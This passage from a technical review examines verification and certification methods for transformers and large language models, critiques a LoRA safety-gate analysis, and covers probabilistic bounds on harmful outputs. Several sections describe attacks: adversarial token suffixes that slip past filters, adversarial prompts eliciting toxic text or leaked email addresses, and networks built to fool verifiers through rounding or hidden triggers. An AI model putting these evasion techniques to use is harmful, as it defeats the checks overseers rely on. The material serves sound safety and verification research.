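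They tested the method on small image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens. One model had a single attention layer, used 49 patches, and distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, CROWN certified 46.5% of the correctly classified images, and the new method certified 92.5%. With all ten digits, 16 patches and a change of up to 0.02, the figures fell to 3.3% and 12.9%.

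The gains shrink when other operations follow the attention layer. One test used a model with one complete block, without normalization, that had an accuracy of 70.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes. The verifier used the better of CROWN's bound and the new one.

| Change per pixel | Certified with CROWN | Certified with the better of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
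| 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| 0.03 | 0% | 5.8% |

Verification took 1.13 seconds per image on a block of the same size for handwritten digits. The softmax calculation took about 0.0002 seconds, and almost all the rest went into computing the intervals and later bounds that it relies on. Faster softmax bounds would therefore save almost no time.

On very small attention models, using the exact softmax can be more useful than running a long search. In one set of 24 cases, the new method, which uses the exact softmax, certified 15 and took an average of 0.03 seconds per case. Branch and bound certified 12 and took an average of 268 seconds, with a limit of 600 seconds.

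### Coupling scores with values

Score intervals don't capture that a token determines both its score and its value. Suppose moving a token in one direction raises its score and lowers its value. To find the highest possible output, an interval method combines the highest score with the highest value, even though no position of the token produces both.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that this error does not become negligible for small changes. Halving the permitted change halves both the range of possible outputs and the interval method's error, so the bound overestimates the output's movement by about the same percentage however small the change is.

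His alternative adds a variable for each product in the problem, such as a change in the query times a change in a key. True products always form a positive semidefinite matrix, a constraint an optimizer can handle efficiently. The optimizer can then relate a token's score to its value instead of treating them as independent.

The exponentials in the softmax need two constraints. If t is the logarithm of a weight a, then a must be at least e^t and at most e^t. The first condition describes a convex set, so the method can impose it exactly with an exponential cone. The second doesn't, so the method replaces the curve e^t with the straight line joining its endpoints over t's interval. For an interval of width w, the line is above the curve by at most w²/8 times the largest value of e^t on the interval. This is 0.5% of that value at a width of 0.2 and about 0.13% at a width of 0.1.

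Ataei proves that the whole error shrinks with the square of the permitted change. Halving the change cuts the error to about a quarter and halves the error relative to the range of the output.

He also traces the difficulty of exact verification in attention to the product of the query and the key. If the numbers in both can vary independently within intervals, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard even for two tokens. When the score can vary by between about 1.1 and 2, no efficient algorithm can always come within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. The softmax, by contrast, limits the effect of changes in the scores. If no score changes by more than 0.1, the changes in all the weights add up to at most 0.1, however many tokens there are.

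If the query is fixed, the exact maximum becomes easy to compute. To ask whether the output can exceed some number λ, we ask whether this sum can be positive:

e^(s₁)·(v₁ − λ) + … + e^(sₙ)·(vₙ − λ)

Here vⱼ is the value of token j along the direction being checked. If the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so we can maximize the terms separately and then search for the λ at which the sum of these maxima is zero.

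The same approach works for lists of replacement words, because we can try each candidate for the query in turn. A sentence of 20 words with ten candidates each has 10²⁰ possible versions, but the calculation requires only about 2,000 scores. Unlike a ball around a word's embedding, this method tests actual word replacements. However, the result is exact only for one attention head that reads the words directly. In later layers, each token already depends on many words, so the terms no longer separate.

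Ataei tested the conic method on every head of GPT-2 small and found its bounds tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on all of them, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The tests changed tokens that were already normalized, and each certificate covers a single head. A certificate for the whole model would also have to bound normalization, the two-layer networks and how changes in one block affect the next.

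Some of this looseness comes from handling one operation at a time, as CROWN does. Ataei proves that such methods add up the largest curvature error of each operation, even when no single input could produce all of those errors at once. In his tests on GPT-2 blocks, CROWN's looseness was close to what this result predicts.

### The size of the models verified so far

The table lists the largest or most complete model in each group of results, including the transformer benchmark from the 2026 verification competition.

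| Work | Model | What may change | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 competition winner | Vision transformers, up to 76,000 weights | Image pixels | 123 of 200 properties proved | Limit of 100 s |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | One block, about 8,000 weights | Each pixel by 0.02 | 14.0% of images certified | About 1 s |
| Liu and colleagues | Six layers, about 9 million weights | One word's list of numbers | Radius up to 3.6 times the 2020 method's | 11–16 min |
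| Liu and colleagues | TinyBERT, four layers, about 14.5 million weights | One word's list of numbers | Radius up to about 2.7 times the 2020 method's | 3–5 min |
| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 small | Normalized tokens | Bounds typically 4–20 times tighter than CROWN's | 1.4 s for a million tokens, with a simpler bound |

(The figures of 8,000 and 9 million are calculated from the layer sizes and leave out the layers that turn images or words into lists of numbers.)

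Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language model in Scrivens's experiments, has 28 layers and 7.6 billion weights, more than 500 times as many as TinyBERT. It is still small by current standards. Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, has about a trillion weights and can process about 128,000 tokens at once.

The properties proved are also much simpler than those a safety gate for a language model would need. Each proof for a complete classifier shows that a small change to one image or one review can't change the label. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a proof about an answer would have to cover hundreds of steps.

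### Transformers trained with a limit

Developers can train a transformer whose Lipschitz constant stays small, as they do for image networks, instead of bounding an ordinary one. Newhouse and colleagues tried this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), limiting the norms of the weight matrices throughout training and leaving out layer normalization.

A model with 2 million weights and a Lipschitz bound of 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token in Shakespeare's text. On ordinary internet text, a model with 145 million weights and a bound of 10 reached 21% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for a standard model. Models of this size matched the standard model only when the bound was allowed to rise to 10²⁶⁴.

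A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is formally valid, but the radius it gives is effectively zero. The model's true constant may be far smaller, since the bound still multiplies the worst cases of all the layers. The result with a bound of 10 shows that a model of this size can have a useful constant, but it loses almost half its accuracy.

### Testing the bound for LoRA

For changes to the weights, Scrivens derives a constant that applies to LoRA fine-tuning. He concludes that about two training steps fit inside the safe ball of a model the size of Qwen-7B. The derivation leaves out several factors, so it does not support that conclusion.

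The matrix that LoRA adds is a product of two small trained ones, B·A. If the trained numbers change by a distance ‖Δθ‖, Scrivens first bounds the change in the attention output by

‖W_value‖ · ‖W_key‖ · ‖LN(x)‖² / √d_k · √2 · max(‖A‖, ‖B‖) · ‖Δθ‖

where d_k is the length of a key. His next line gives the constant for layer k as

L_k = (‖γ‖/√ε) · (‖W_value‖/√d_k) · √(2p)

where p is the number of matrices in the layer that LoRA adapts. Between the two lines, the norm of the key matrix, the size of A and B, and the squared length of a normalized token have all disappeared. In their place is ‖γ‖/√ε, the steepest slope of normalization. That slope doesn't belong in this step, because changing A and B leaves the layer's own input as it was. The bound depends on how long the normalized tokens are, not on how quickly they change.

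His constants for four models all match the second formula with γ = 1, ε = 0.00001 and p = 2, so we can estimate the effect of the substitution. In the Qwen-sized model, the squared length of a normalized token can reach 3,584, which is about 11 times the 316 that replaced it.

The first line also seems to be missing a factor. By Ataei's softmax result, the attention weights change in total by no more than the largest change in any score. To bound the change in the output, we multiply this by the length of the values, which can be as large as ‖W_value‖·‖LN(x)‖. The length of a normalized token therefore enters a third time, which contributes another factor of up to 60. Together, the two corrections make the constant about 680 times as large. Restoring the norms of the key matrix and of A and B could then raise or lower it.

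The larger omission concerns depth. A change in one layer passes through all the later ones, and in his appendix Scrivens correctly multiplies by their constants:

change in output ≤ Σ L_k · ‖Δθ_k‖ · (product of the constants of all later layers)

Proposition 3, his formal statement of the result, leaves out this product. His table of radii appears to leave it out too, because each radius equals 0.3 divided by the number of layers and by L_k. The 0.3 is presumably the margin, which he doesn't give for this table. The last column below shows what the first layer's radius would be if every later layer had a constant of 2.

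| Model | Layers | L_k | 0.3/(layers · L_k) | Reported radius | First layer's radius with the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 2 | 259.7 | 0.00058 | 0.00058 | 0.00029 |
| Small | 6 | 165.2 | 0.00030 | 0.00030 | 0.0000095 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 142.5 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 | 0.000000086 |
| Qwen-7B | 28 | 94.0 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 | 0.00000000000085 |

For the Qwen-sized model, 27 layers follow the first, and 2²⁷ is about 134 million. Scrivens counts 2.3 training steps inside the reported radius, which implies a step length of about 0.00005. Including the product would make one step about 60 million times as long as the first layer's radius.

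The constant of 2 is an illustration. If each later layer had a constant of 1.1, the first layer's radius would shrink by a factor of 13; with 1.5, the factor would be about 57,000. But a proof can use such small constants only if someone has established them for the frozen layers. With the worst-case slope of normalization, the bound for a single block was about 100,000.

A finite bound exists for a transformer because normalization limits the length of every token that attention reads, but the resulting radius is too small to allow any useful change. Scrivens instead identifies efficient computation as the open problem, arguing that Proposition 3 proves that a suitable bound exists for language models. But the frozen layers' constants need to be calculated only once, as he points out, so computing a simple version of the bound isn't the main difficulty. His test on GPT-2 used a constant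 estimated from samples, so it neither relies on this bound nor supports it.

No layers follow the last one, so its radius would shrink only by the factors missing from the attention bound. A gate based on the corrected formula might accept very small changes to the last few layers while leaving the early ones almost frozen, as with the interval bounds of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues.

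## Which properties of a large language model can be certified

Even a tight bound can only certify a precisely stated property, and nobody has a complete formal definition of a harmless answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) instead uses a test that a computer can run on any finished answer, such as a list of forbidden strings, a set of rules for spotting insecure code, or a classifier, and proves statements about that test. If the test is a classifier, the proof covers only what the classifier would decide, including its mistakes.

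Researchers have proved statements of this kind about models with up to 70 billion weights. The proofs don't use Lipschitz balls, and each covers only a single prompt, a random prompt from a stated source, or a filter that screens the model's prompts.

### Distances between texts

A Lipschitz certificate also needs a measure of distance that fits the property. For inputs, the usual choice is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, object that a prompt is a string of separate tokens, so a bound on embedding distances doesn't match what we want to control. Words that appear in similar sentences tend to have similar embeddings, so "safe" and "unsafe" may lie close together even though swapping them reverses a request. By contrast, translating the request into French changes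 almost every token but keeps its meaning.

A safety measure based on a model's outputs can jump after a tiny change to the weights. Suppose we measure safety as the share of ten test prompts that a model handles correctly, and the model always picks the most probable next token. A small change to the weights leaves an answer unchanged until a different token becomes the most probable at some position. The rest of the answer can then change too, and the pass rate may drop by 0.1. If this happens when the weights move by 0.000001, the Lipschitz constant L must be at least 100,000, and an even smaller move can cause the same drop. The pass rate therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant unless it never changes.

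We can avoid the jumps by sampling tokens from the model and measuring the probability that an answer passes. This probability changes smoothly with the weights, but our bound on the change is weak for long answers. If a change to the weights shifts the probability of any set of next tokens by at most t, it can shift the probability of any set of n-token answers by up to n·t. To guarantee a shift below 0.1 for 128 tokens, we need t below about 0.0008. By Ataei's result on the softmax, this argument covers only changes that move no token's score by more than about 0.0016.

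### The ball around GPT-2

In his GPT-2 test, Scrivens defined safety by perplexity, a smooth quantity. After 30 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trained 147,456 parameters, the model's perplexity was 16.3. The safety limit was twice that perplexity.

Perplexity is easier to bound than a pass rate, but a perplexity test only checks whether the model still predicts text well. It can't show that the model's answers are harmless, because a model that gives fluent instructions for a crime can also have a low perplexity.

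To estimate L, Scrivens moved the weights in 100 random directions and multiplied the steepest slope by five, which gave 0.168. The margin was 16.31, so the radius m/L would be about 97. He capped the radius at half the length of the vector of trained weights, which is 2.53, so the cap, not the Lipschitz constant, set the size of the ball he tested.

His own samples make the larger radius doubtful. He drew 100 points from outside the smaller ball, and the 8 unsafe ones all lay more than 1.5 times that ball's radius from the centre. Unless all 8 were more than 38 times that radius away, the ball of radius 97 contains unsafe points, and the constant is too low despite its safety factor. This would not be surprising, because in the linear example from the discussion of sampling, 100 random directions in a space of this size would give a constant nearly 30 times too low, even after multiplying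 by five.

All 50 points tested inside the ball were safe, so with 95% confidence at most about 6% of the ball is unsafe. Perplexity at these points rose by no more than 0.05, while the Lipschitz constant allows a rise of 0.43 at the edge. If the bound were tight, the rise would have been close to that limit, so Scrivens is wrong to take the small rise as confirmation that it is tight.

He also reports a true positive rate of 0.352, which is the 50 safe points inside the ball divided by all 142 safe points he sampled. This rate depends on how many points he chose to draw from each region, so it does not estimate how often the gate would accept a safe training step. If he had drawn 500 safe points inside the ball instead of 50, the rate would have been 0.845 for the same gate.

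### The ball around Qwen

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Scrivens used an oracle closer to what people mean by safety, the pass rate on ten adversarial prompts. He ran 200 LoRA training steps and estimated a constant for each layer by finite differences, again with a safety factor of five. The constants added up to 90.59. All ten prompts passed, so he set the margin to 1.0 and the radius to 1.0/90.59, or 0.0110.

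The ball accepted 158 steps, and the oracle checked 42. These add up to 200, so the oracle seems to have run only on the steps that the ball rejected. The run with fifty prompts has the same pattern, with 151 acceptances and 49 checks. The experiment therefore didn't measure the false acceptance rate, because nobody checked the accepted steps. "Zero detected safety violations" in the first run means that the oracle found no violations in the 42 steps that the ball rejected.

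| | Ten prompts | Fifty prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the ball accepted | 158 | 151 |
| Steps the oracle checked | 42 | 49 |
| Steps the oracle rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Final pass rate | 100% | 98% |
| Final model safe, by the oracle | Yes | No |

The final model in the second run failed one of its fifty prompts, so Scrivens lists it as unsafe. If the run started from a safe model and the gate made no false acceptances, the final model should also be safe. Either the ball accepted an unsafe step, or the system kept a step that the oracle had rejected.

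That result also shows that the margin was too large. If one failure in fifty makes a model unsafe, a model that passes every prompt is at most 0.02 away from a violation. With the same constants, the radius would be 0.0002, a fiftieth of the first run's radius.

Scrivens describes his method as independent of the oracle because the ball accepted about as many steps in both runs, which used different definitions of safety. But a stricter definition should reduce the margin, and with it the number of accepted steps. The similar counts suggest that acceptance depended on little besides how far the weights had moved.

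Most of the movement also seems to have happened outside the balls. Scrivens reports a total displacement of 2.583, which is 234 times the radius. If this is the distance from the starting point, as in his robot tests, 43 balls of radius 0.0110 can account for at most 0.47, or less than a fifth of it, even though 79% of the steps fell within them. The rest would come from the 42 steps outside the balls, which the oracle checked, unless later balls were much larger than the first.

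The reported time saving is also uncertain. Scrivens says the 42 checks took about 21 minutes instead of 100, but lists the whole run at 754 seconds, which is under 13 minutes.

He claims zero error only if the estimated constants are valid upper bounds. For a pass rate, they can't be, because no finite constant exists. If the finite differences measured something smoother, such as the model's scores, an upper bound could exist, but it would not limit the number of failed prompts without a further argument. If he again sampled random directions, as with GPT-2, the estimates are probably too low in either case, even with the factor of five.

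### Bounding the answers to one prompt

For fixed weights and a fixed prompt, BEAVER bounds the probability P that an answer passes a test. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities. This repeats until the program draws an end marker. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and P is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that pass.

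There are far too many answers to list, so Wadhwa and colleagues explore them in order of probability:

1. Start with an empty text, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable text that is still unresolved.
3. If it is a finished answer, run the test and record whether it passes.
4. If it is unfinished, run the model once and add every possible continuation to the list.
5. Stop when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the computing budget runs out.

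At every point, P is at least the total probability of the answers that have passed, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed. For example, if the answers found so far total 0.55 for passes and 0.15 for failures, 0.30 is unresolved and P lies between 0.55 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if P is below 0.9, so they could already certify this one as risky.

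These bounds are deterministic, with no chance of error from sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no verifier expanding one text at a time can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model.

The experiments tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights on 300 prompts per task. The prompts included adversarial instructions meant to bring out bad behaviour. A set of rules checked code for insecure patterns in C and C++, and the Detoxify classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, checked for toxicity. Answers could have up to 32 tokens.

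| Model | Code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues processed 32 prompts at once and finished all 300 in under 25 minutes on one H100 graphics processor (two for the largest model). BEAVER needs far less computation per weight than any of the transformer verifiers in the previous section because its prompt is fixed. It runs the model on actual texts, whereas those verifiers have to cover every input in a region.

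"Safe" is a weak label because a prompt with that label can still produce a failing answer one time in ten. A stricter threshold would require the search to resolve almost all of the probability, but on the toxicity prompts, between 22% and 39% was still unresolved on average when the search stopped.

BEAVER finds risky prompts more easily, because it only has to find failing answers with a total probability above 10%. For toxicity, it certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. But that sampling method also had to reach certainty, by adding up the exact probabilities of the answers it drew. A statistical test that accepts less than certainty would often need less computing. If the first two sampled answers both fail, we can be 99% confident that the failure rate is above 10%. This would happen often with Llama-3.3-70B, whose answers failed at least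 76% of the time on average. Drawing two answers takes at most 64 runs of the model, while BEAVER used 511 on average. BEAVER's advantage is that its verdict is certain and repeatable.

Answer length is the main obstacle. If each token a model draws has a probability of about 0.8, a typical answer of 32 tokens has a probability of 0.0008, just below the tolerance of 0.001 in these tests. At 500 tokens, the probability is below 10⁻⁴⁸, so the search would resolve almost none of the answers. Wadhwa and colleagues name longer answers as the next step.

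They also applied the method to models that write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and bounded the answers that could follow each chain. Among the chains whose draft code passed the test, 22% led to an answer certified as risky in one model and 49% in another, so a check of the reasoning alone would miss these cases.

### Searching for rare harmful answers

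When harmful answers are very rare, a search that checks the most probable answers first may never reach them. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use the model's activations to steer the search. They average the activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt separately, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. This gives a direction in which activations tend to move when the model writes something harmful. The search then prioritizes texts that are probable and whose activations point in that direction.

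The lower bound holds even if the direction is wrong, though a poor direction makes it smaller. Each harmful answer that the search finds has an exact probability, and the probabilities of different harmful answers can't add up to more than the total probability of a harmful answer.

Nazeri and colleagues get an upper bound by drawing random answers and calculating a Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact form of the calculation behind the 3/n rule. Each row in the table uses a budget of 1,000 tokens and draws from the model's ten most probable tokens at each step, without making the likely ones more likely.

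| Model | Subject of the prompt | Proven lower bound | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | An explosive, for authorised use | 0.00000000000002 | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | An explosive, for a bomb | 0.0000004 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 0.0000000008 | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Robbing a bank | 0.00000002 | 0.102 |

An experiment with several settings took about an hour on an H100. In the second row, the upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower bound, so the true probability is very uncertain.

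Accepting a model requires the upper bound on the chance of a harmful answer, and sampling can lower that bound only slowly. The lower bound can justify rejecting a model only if it is large enough to matter. When a model draws from its whole vocabulary, the softmax gives every possible answer some probability, so the chance of a harmful answer is never zero. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model can't be certified as safe. This is true if "safe" means a probability of zero, but most developers would accept a chance of one in a trillion.

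The test of harm also affects what these numbers mean. For three of the four prompts, an answer counts as harmful if it contains one of three listed words or phrases. The list for explosives includes "acetic acid", the acid in vinegar, so an answer can count as harmful without helping anyone make explosives. The test could also miss an answer that gives useful help but contains none of the listed terms.

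Wadhwa and colleagues built a version of this method that runs on many prompts. They report that it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did with the same budget.

### Random prompts from a stated source

Users send a model many different prompts, so a bound for a single prompt covers little. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. A developer writes a program that generates random prompts, then runs the model on a sample of them and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for how often its answers are acceptable.

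Lumos programs represent the possible prompts as a graph. In one example, which Chaudhary and colleagues adapted from earlier work on conversations, each node is a question that might bring out a harmful answer, and a line joins two questions with similar meanings. The program draws a random path through the graph and sends the model the questions along it in order, so the conversation stays on topic. The certificate bounds the probability that a conversation drawn this way contains a harmful answer.

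The method treats the model as a black box, so its size and design don't matter. It also works for images. Chaudhary and colleagues wrote a program that generates driving scenes and found that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, gave wrong or unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90% when the car had to turn right in the rain. Another model, LLaVA, sometimes advised driving ahead when a road barrier was dangerously close.

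They argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed language models, because methods that analyse the network don't scale, lose precision and need weights that companies keep private. But like any bound from random tests, the guarantee is useful only if the stated distribution resembles the prompts that users and attackers will send. An advantage over an ordinary benchmark is that anyone can read the program and object to what it leaves out.

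Developers can combine the two kinds of certificate by drawing random prompts and running BEAVER on each. Chaudhary and colleagues did this and found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses on prompts drawn from their adversarial distribution.

Wadhwa and colleagues ran a similar test with addresses from the leaked emails of Enron, a former energy company, and answers of up to 16 tokens. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their distribution are risky for each of the five models. A risky prompt makes the model leak an address more than 10% of the time, so this proves only that at least 4.2% of all answers leak one. For toxicity, the proven lower bound on the share of risky prompts ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to more than 80% for three of the other models.

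### Filters that withstand added words

Attackers often add a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request so that a filter no longer recognises it. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defence that gives a guarantee against such additions. To guard against up to 20 tokens added at the end, the filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt with the last token removed, then with the last two removed, and so on up to 20. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

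If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original request, so the system blocks the prompt whenever the filter would have blocked that request. This proof holds for a filter of any size and requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor access to the weights.

The certificate covers only the harmful requests that the filter recognises in their original form. If the filter recognises 95% of them, the other 5% are not covered. The certificate also doesn't cover requests that an attacker rewords, translates or hides in a story.

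More checks also cause more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and the 21 checks were independent, the system would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions of each prompt are so similar.

The number of checks rises quickly if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. A 100-token prompt that may contain up to three added tokens requires 166,751 checks.

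A method closer to randomized smoothing needs fewer checks and also covers replaced words. The system makes many copies of the prompt, keeps each word in a copy with a probability of, say, 10%, and lets the filter vote on the copies. If an attacker replaces k words, a copy contains none of them with probability 0.9^k. Copies without a replaced word are the same as before, so the share of votes can change by at most

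1 − 0.9^k

For k = 3, this limit is 0.27. If 80% of the votes on the original prompt were to block it, at least 53% still are, and the decision stands. For k = 5, the limit is 0.41 and the guarantee fails. The filter also has to identify a harmful request from a tenth of its words, which is often impossible for a short prompt. Keeping more words makes the filter more accurate, but the proof then covers fewer replacements.

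### Replacing the model with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues suggest translating a transformer into a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads a text. Each move has a weight, and the automaton scores a text by multiplying the weights along each possible path and adding the results. Established algorithms can compare such automata and check their properties.

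The translation first rewrites attention as a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates running totals. It then fills a table with the network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length. If a few patterns explain most of the table, they become the states of the automaton.

So far this is a theoretical proposal for single-layer transformers. The running totals depend on the query of the last token, so the recurrent network needs that token before it reads the first one, or has to keep separate totals for every token that might come last. The table would also have 2.5 billion rows and as many columns for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, if it allows beginnings and endings of up to two tokens. The automaton only approximates the model, so a proof about the automaton applies to the model only if the error is small enough. Agarwal and colleagues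 propose a statistical test for whether a model's outputs are close to those of some automaton, which would give a confidence level instead of certainty.

### Certifying a small guard

If a large model is too hard to verify, developers could certify a smaller program that checks its answers. For some properties this is easy. A program can guarantee that a system never releases any of the 3,294 Enron addresses in BEAVER's privacy test by searching every answer for them before the user sees it. This check is sound and complete for the exact strings, however large the model is, but it would miss an address written out in words. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that it doesn't help when developers publish the weights, because anyone who runs the model can remove the check.

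A linear probe is easy to certify too. Its score is w·a + b, so the score changes by at most the length of w times the size of the change in the activations a. If the length of w is 0.5 and the score is 3 above the threshold, the probe will keep flagging the exchange as long as the activations move by less than 6. However, an attacker changes the words of the prompt, and to prove that a reworded prompt moves the activations by less than 6, we would need a bound on the large model that produces them.

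A small transformer that reads the text directly avoids this difficulty. The verifiers in the previous section can handle some such models, including TinyBERT. They could prove that a guard still blocks a particular text after certain small changes, such as replacing words from a fixed list. Like the certificates for image classifiers, the proof would not show that the decision was right or cover other harmful texts. A guard that blocks everything would pass this test, so developers would still have to measure a guard's error rates on labelled examples.

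A small model can also limit what a large one releases in response to any prompt at all. Emde and colleagues proposed a check of this kind in 2025. They train a small guide model on text from the permitted subject, for example a bank's customer service. The large model writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the system releases it only if

M(y|x) ≤ c·G(y)

where M(y|x) is the probability the large model gave the answer, G(y) is the probability the guide gives it without seeing the prompt, and c is a fixed number. If the large model gets one attempt, the chance that the system releases y is at most c·G(y), whatever the prompt was. An attacker can influence M but not G.

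The large model receives the question as input and the guide doesn't, so c has to be large enough to let ordinary answers through. If having the question makes each token four times as likely on average, a 100-token answer needs a c of about 10⁶⁰. This still rules out any particular off-topic answer to which the guide gives a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰. Ruling out all harmful answers together would require the guide's total probability of writing any of them to be far below 10⁻⁶⁰. No feasible amount of sampling could establish that, and calculating it directly would first require a definition of which answers are harmful.

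## Whether a proof about a model holds for the deployed system

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer stores each number with a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the deployed program computes a slightly different function. That program also interacts with people and other software that the proof doesn't describe. A correct certificate may therefore not cover the deployed system.

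### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then subtracting 1,000 would give 0, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000. Subtracting first and then adding 4 would give 4. Real computers keep more digits, so the rounding errors are smaller. Rounding to single precision, a standard format, changes a number by at most about one part in 17 million, while the limit for bfloat16, a format common in language models, is one part in 256.

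Graphics processors add thousands of products in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library and how many requests they process at once. The same weights and prompt can therefore give scores that differ in the last digits. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks and so change the rest of the answer.

Such differences also affect BEAVER's bounds, which add up token probabilities computed on one machine. If another machine gives each token a probability 0.1% lower, the probability of a 32-token answer falls by about 3%. Failing answers with a total probability of 10.2% on the first machine would total 9.9% on the second, so BEAVER could no longer certify the prompt as risky.

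For a Lipschitz certificate, we can subtract the rounding error from the margin. Suppose that the program's result never differs from the exact one by more than e. The radius becomes

r = (m − 2e)/L

One e covers the error in the measured margin m, and the other covers the error at the new point. For the robot, with m = 0.3260, an e of 0.0001 would shrink the radius by less than 0.1%.

But we also have to prove that e is large enough. A simple worst-case bound multiplies an error in one layer by the Lipschitz constants of all the later layers, as it does for a change to the weights. In the earlier example, where each of 28 layers at most doubles distances, a single-precision rounding error of 2⁻²⁴ in the first layer could change the output by up to 2²⁷ · 2⁻²⁴ = 8. The real effect is probably far smaller, but with this bound we have to allow for 8.

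### Certified networks that change their answers

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether rounding can invalidate a certificate in practice. They trained small image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They then searched for images that the verifier only just certified, and ran the networks with five standard implementations. In 82 of 320 attempts, they found a permitted change to the image that altered the label, although the verifier had ruled out any such change.

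| Implementation | Failures on handwritten digits (of 32) | Failures on CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics chip, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics chip, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics chip, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, failed in half of its 64 cases.

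Ordinary images should seldom lie so close to the limit, so such a failure would rarely happen by chance, but an attacker can search for these images. CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the borderline versions. When Jia and Rinard could also choose the network, they found false certificates from CROWN too.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) also assumes that an attacker designs the network. Zombori and colleagues built networks whose real behaviour the verifier MIPVerify missed because of rounding in its calculations. MIPVerify certified their simplest design with all three solvers and at every setting they tried, although the network's label did change within the certified region. They also showed that an attacker could add a hidden trigger to an existing classifier that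 the verifier did not detect. A very small change to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect that other attacks are possible.

Verifiers that soundly bound their own rounding errors avoid this weakness, but they may still analyse the theoretical network instead of the deployed one. In 2025, researchers built networks that exploit this difference and mislead every sound verifier they knew of. Such a network can behave normally in one computing environment and switch its labels in another.

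Scrivens's gate is less vulnerable to rounding error when it makes a decision, because the error in a single distance calculation is easy to bound. But its margin and constant must hold for the program that will run. Changing the number format later can also change the weights. If developers stored the robot's 240 weights as 8-bit numbers spaced evenly between −1 and 1, rounding would typically move the weight vector by about 0.035, almost five times the certified radius of 0.0073. They would have to quantize the weights before checking them.

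### Remedies and what they cost

A verifier can use directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three digits, it would place 1/3 + 1/3 between 0.666 and 0.668, a range that contains the true value. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than exact arithmetic, but the analysis has to match the deployed calculation. Switching to the Winograd method or bfloat16 would invalidate the proof or require a new analysis.

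Exact arithmetic keeps every number as a fraction. Jia and Rinard doubt that it would be fast enough for neural networks, and they knew of no deep-learning library that uses it.

Developers can also restrict the network to numbers that the computer handles exactly. Suppose every product in a sum is a multiple of 0.01, and the total rounding error is below 0.005. Rounding the sum to the nearest 0.01 then removes the error, whatever the order of addition. The verifier and the deployed program agree, but the network has to use coarser numbers. Jia and Rinard note that researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

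None of these methods prevents programming mistakes like those found in the 2026 verification competition. One safeguard is to have the verifier write out its proof for a small, separate program to check. For branch and bound, the proof can list every case and the multipliers that make the network's inequalities add up to the required bound. The checker repeats only this arithmetic, using exact fractions, so a bug in the search cannot make it accept a false proof.

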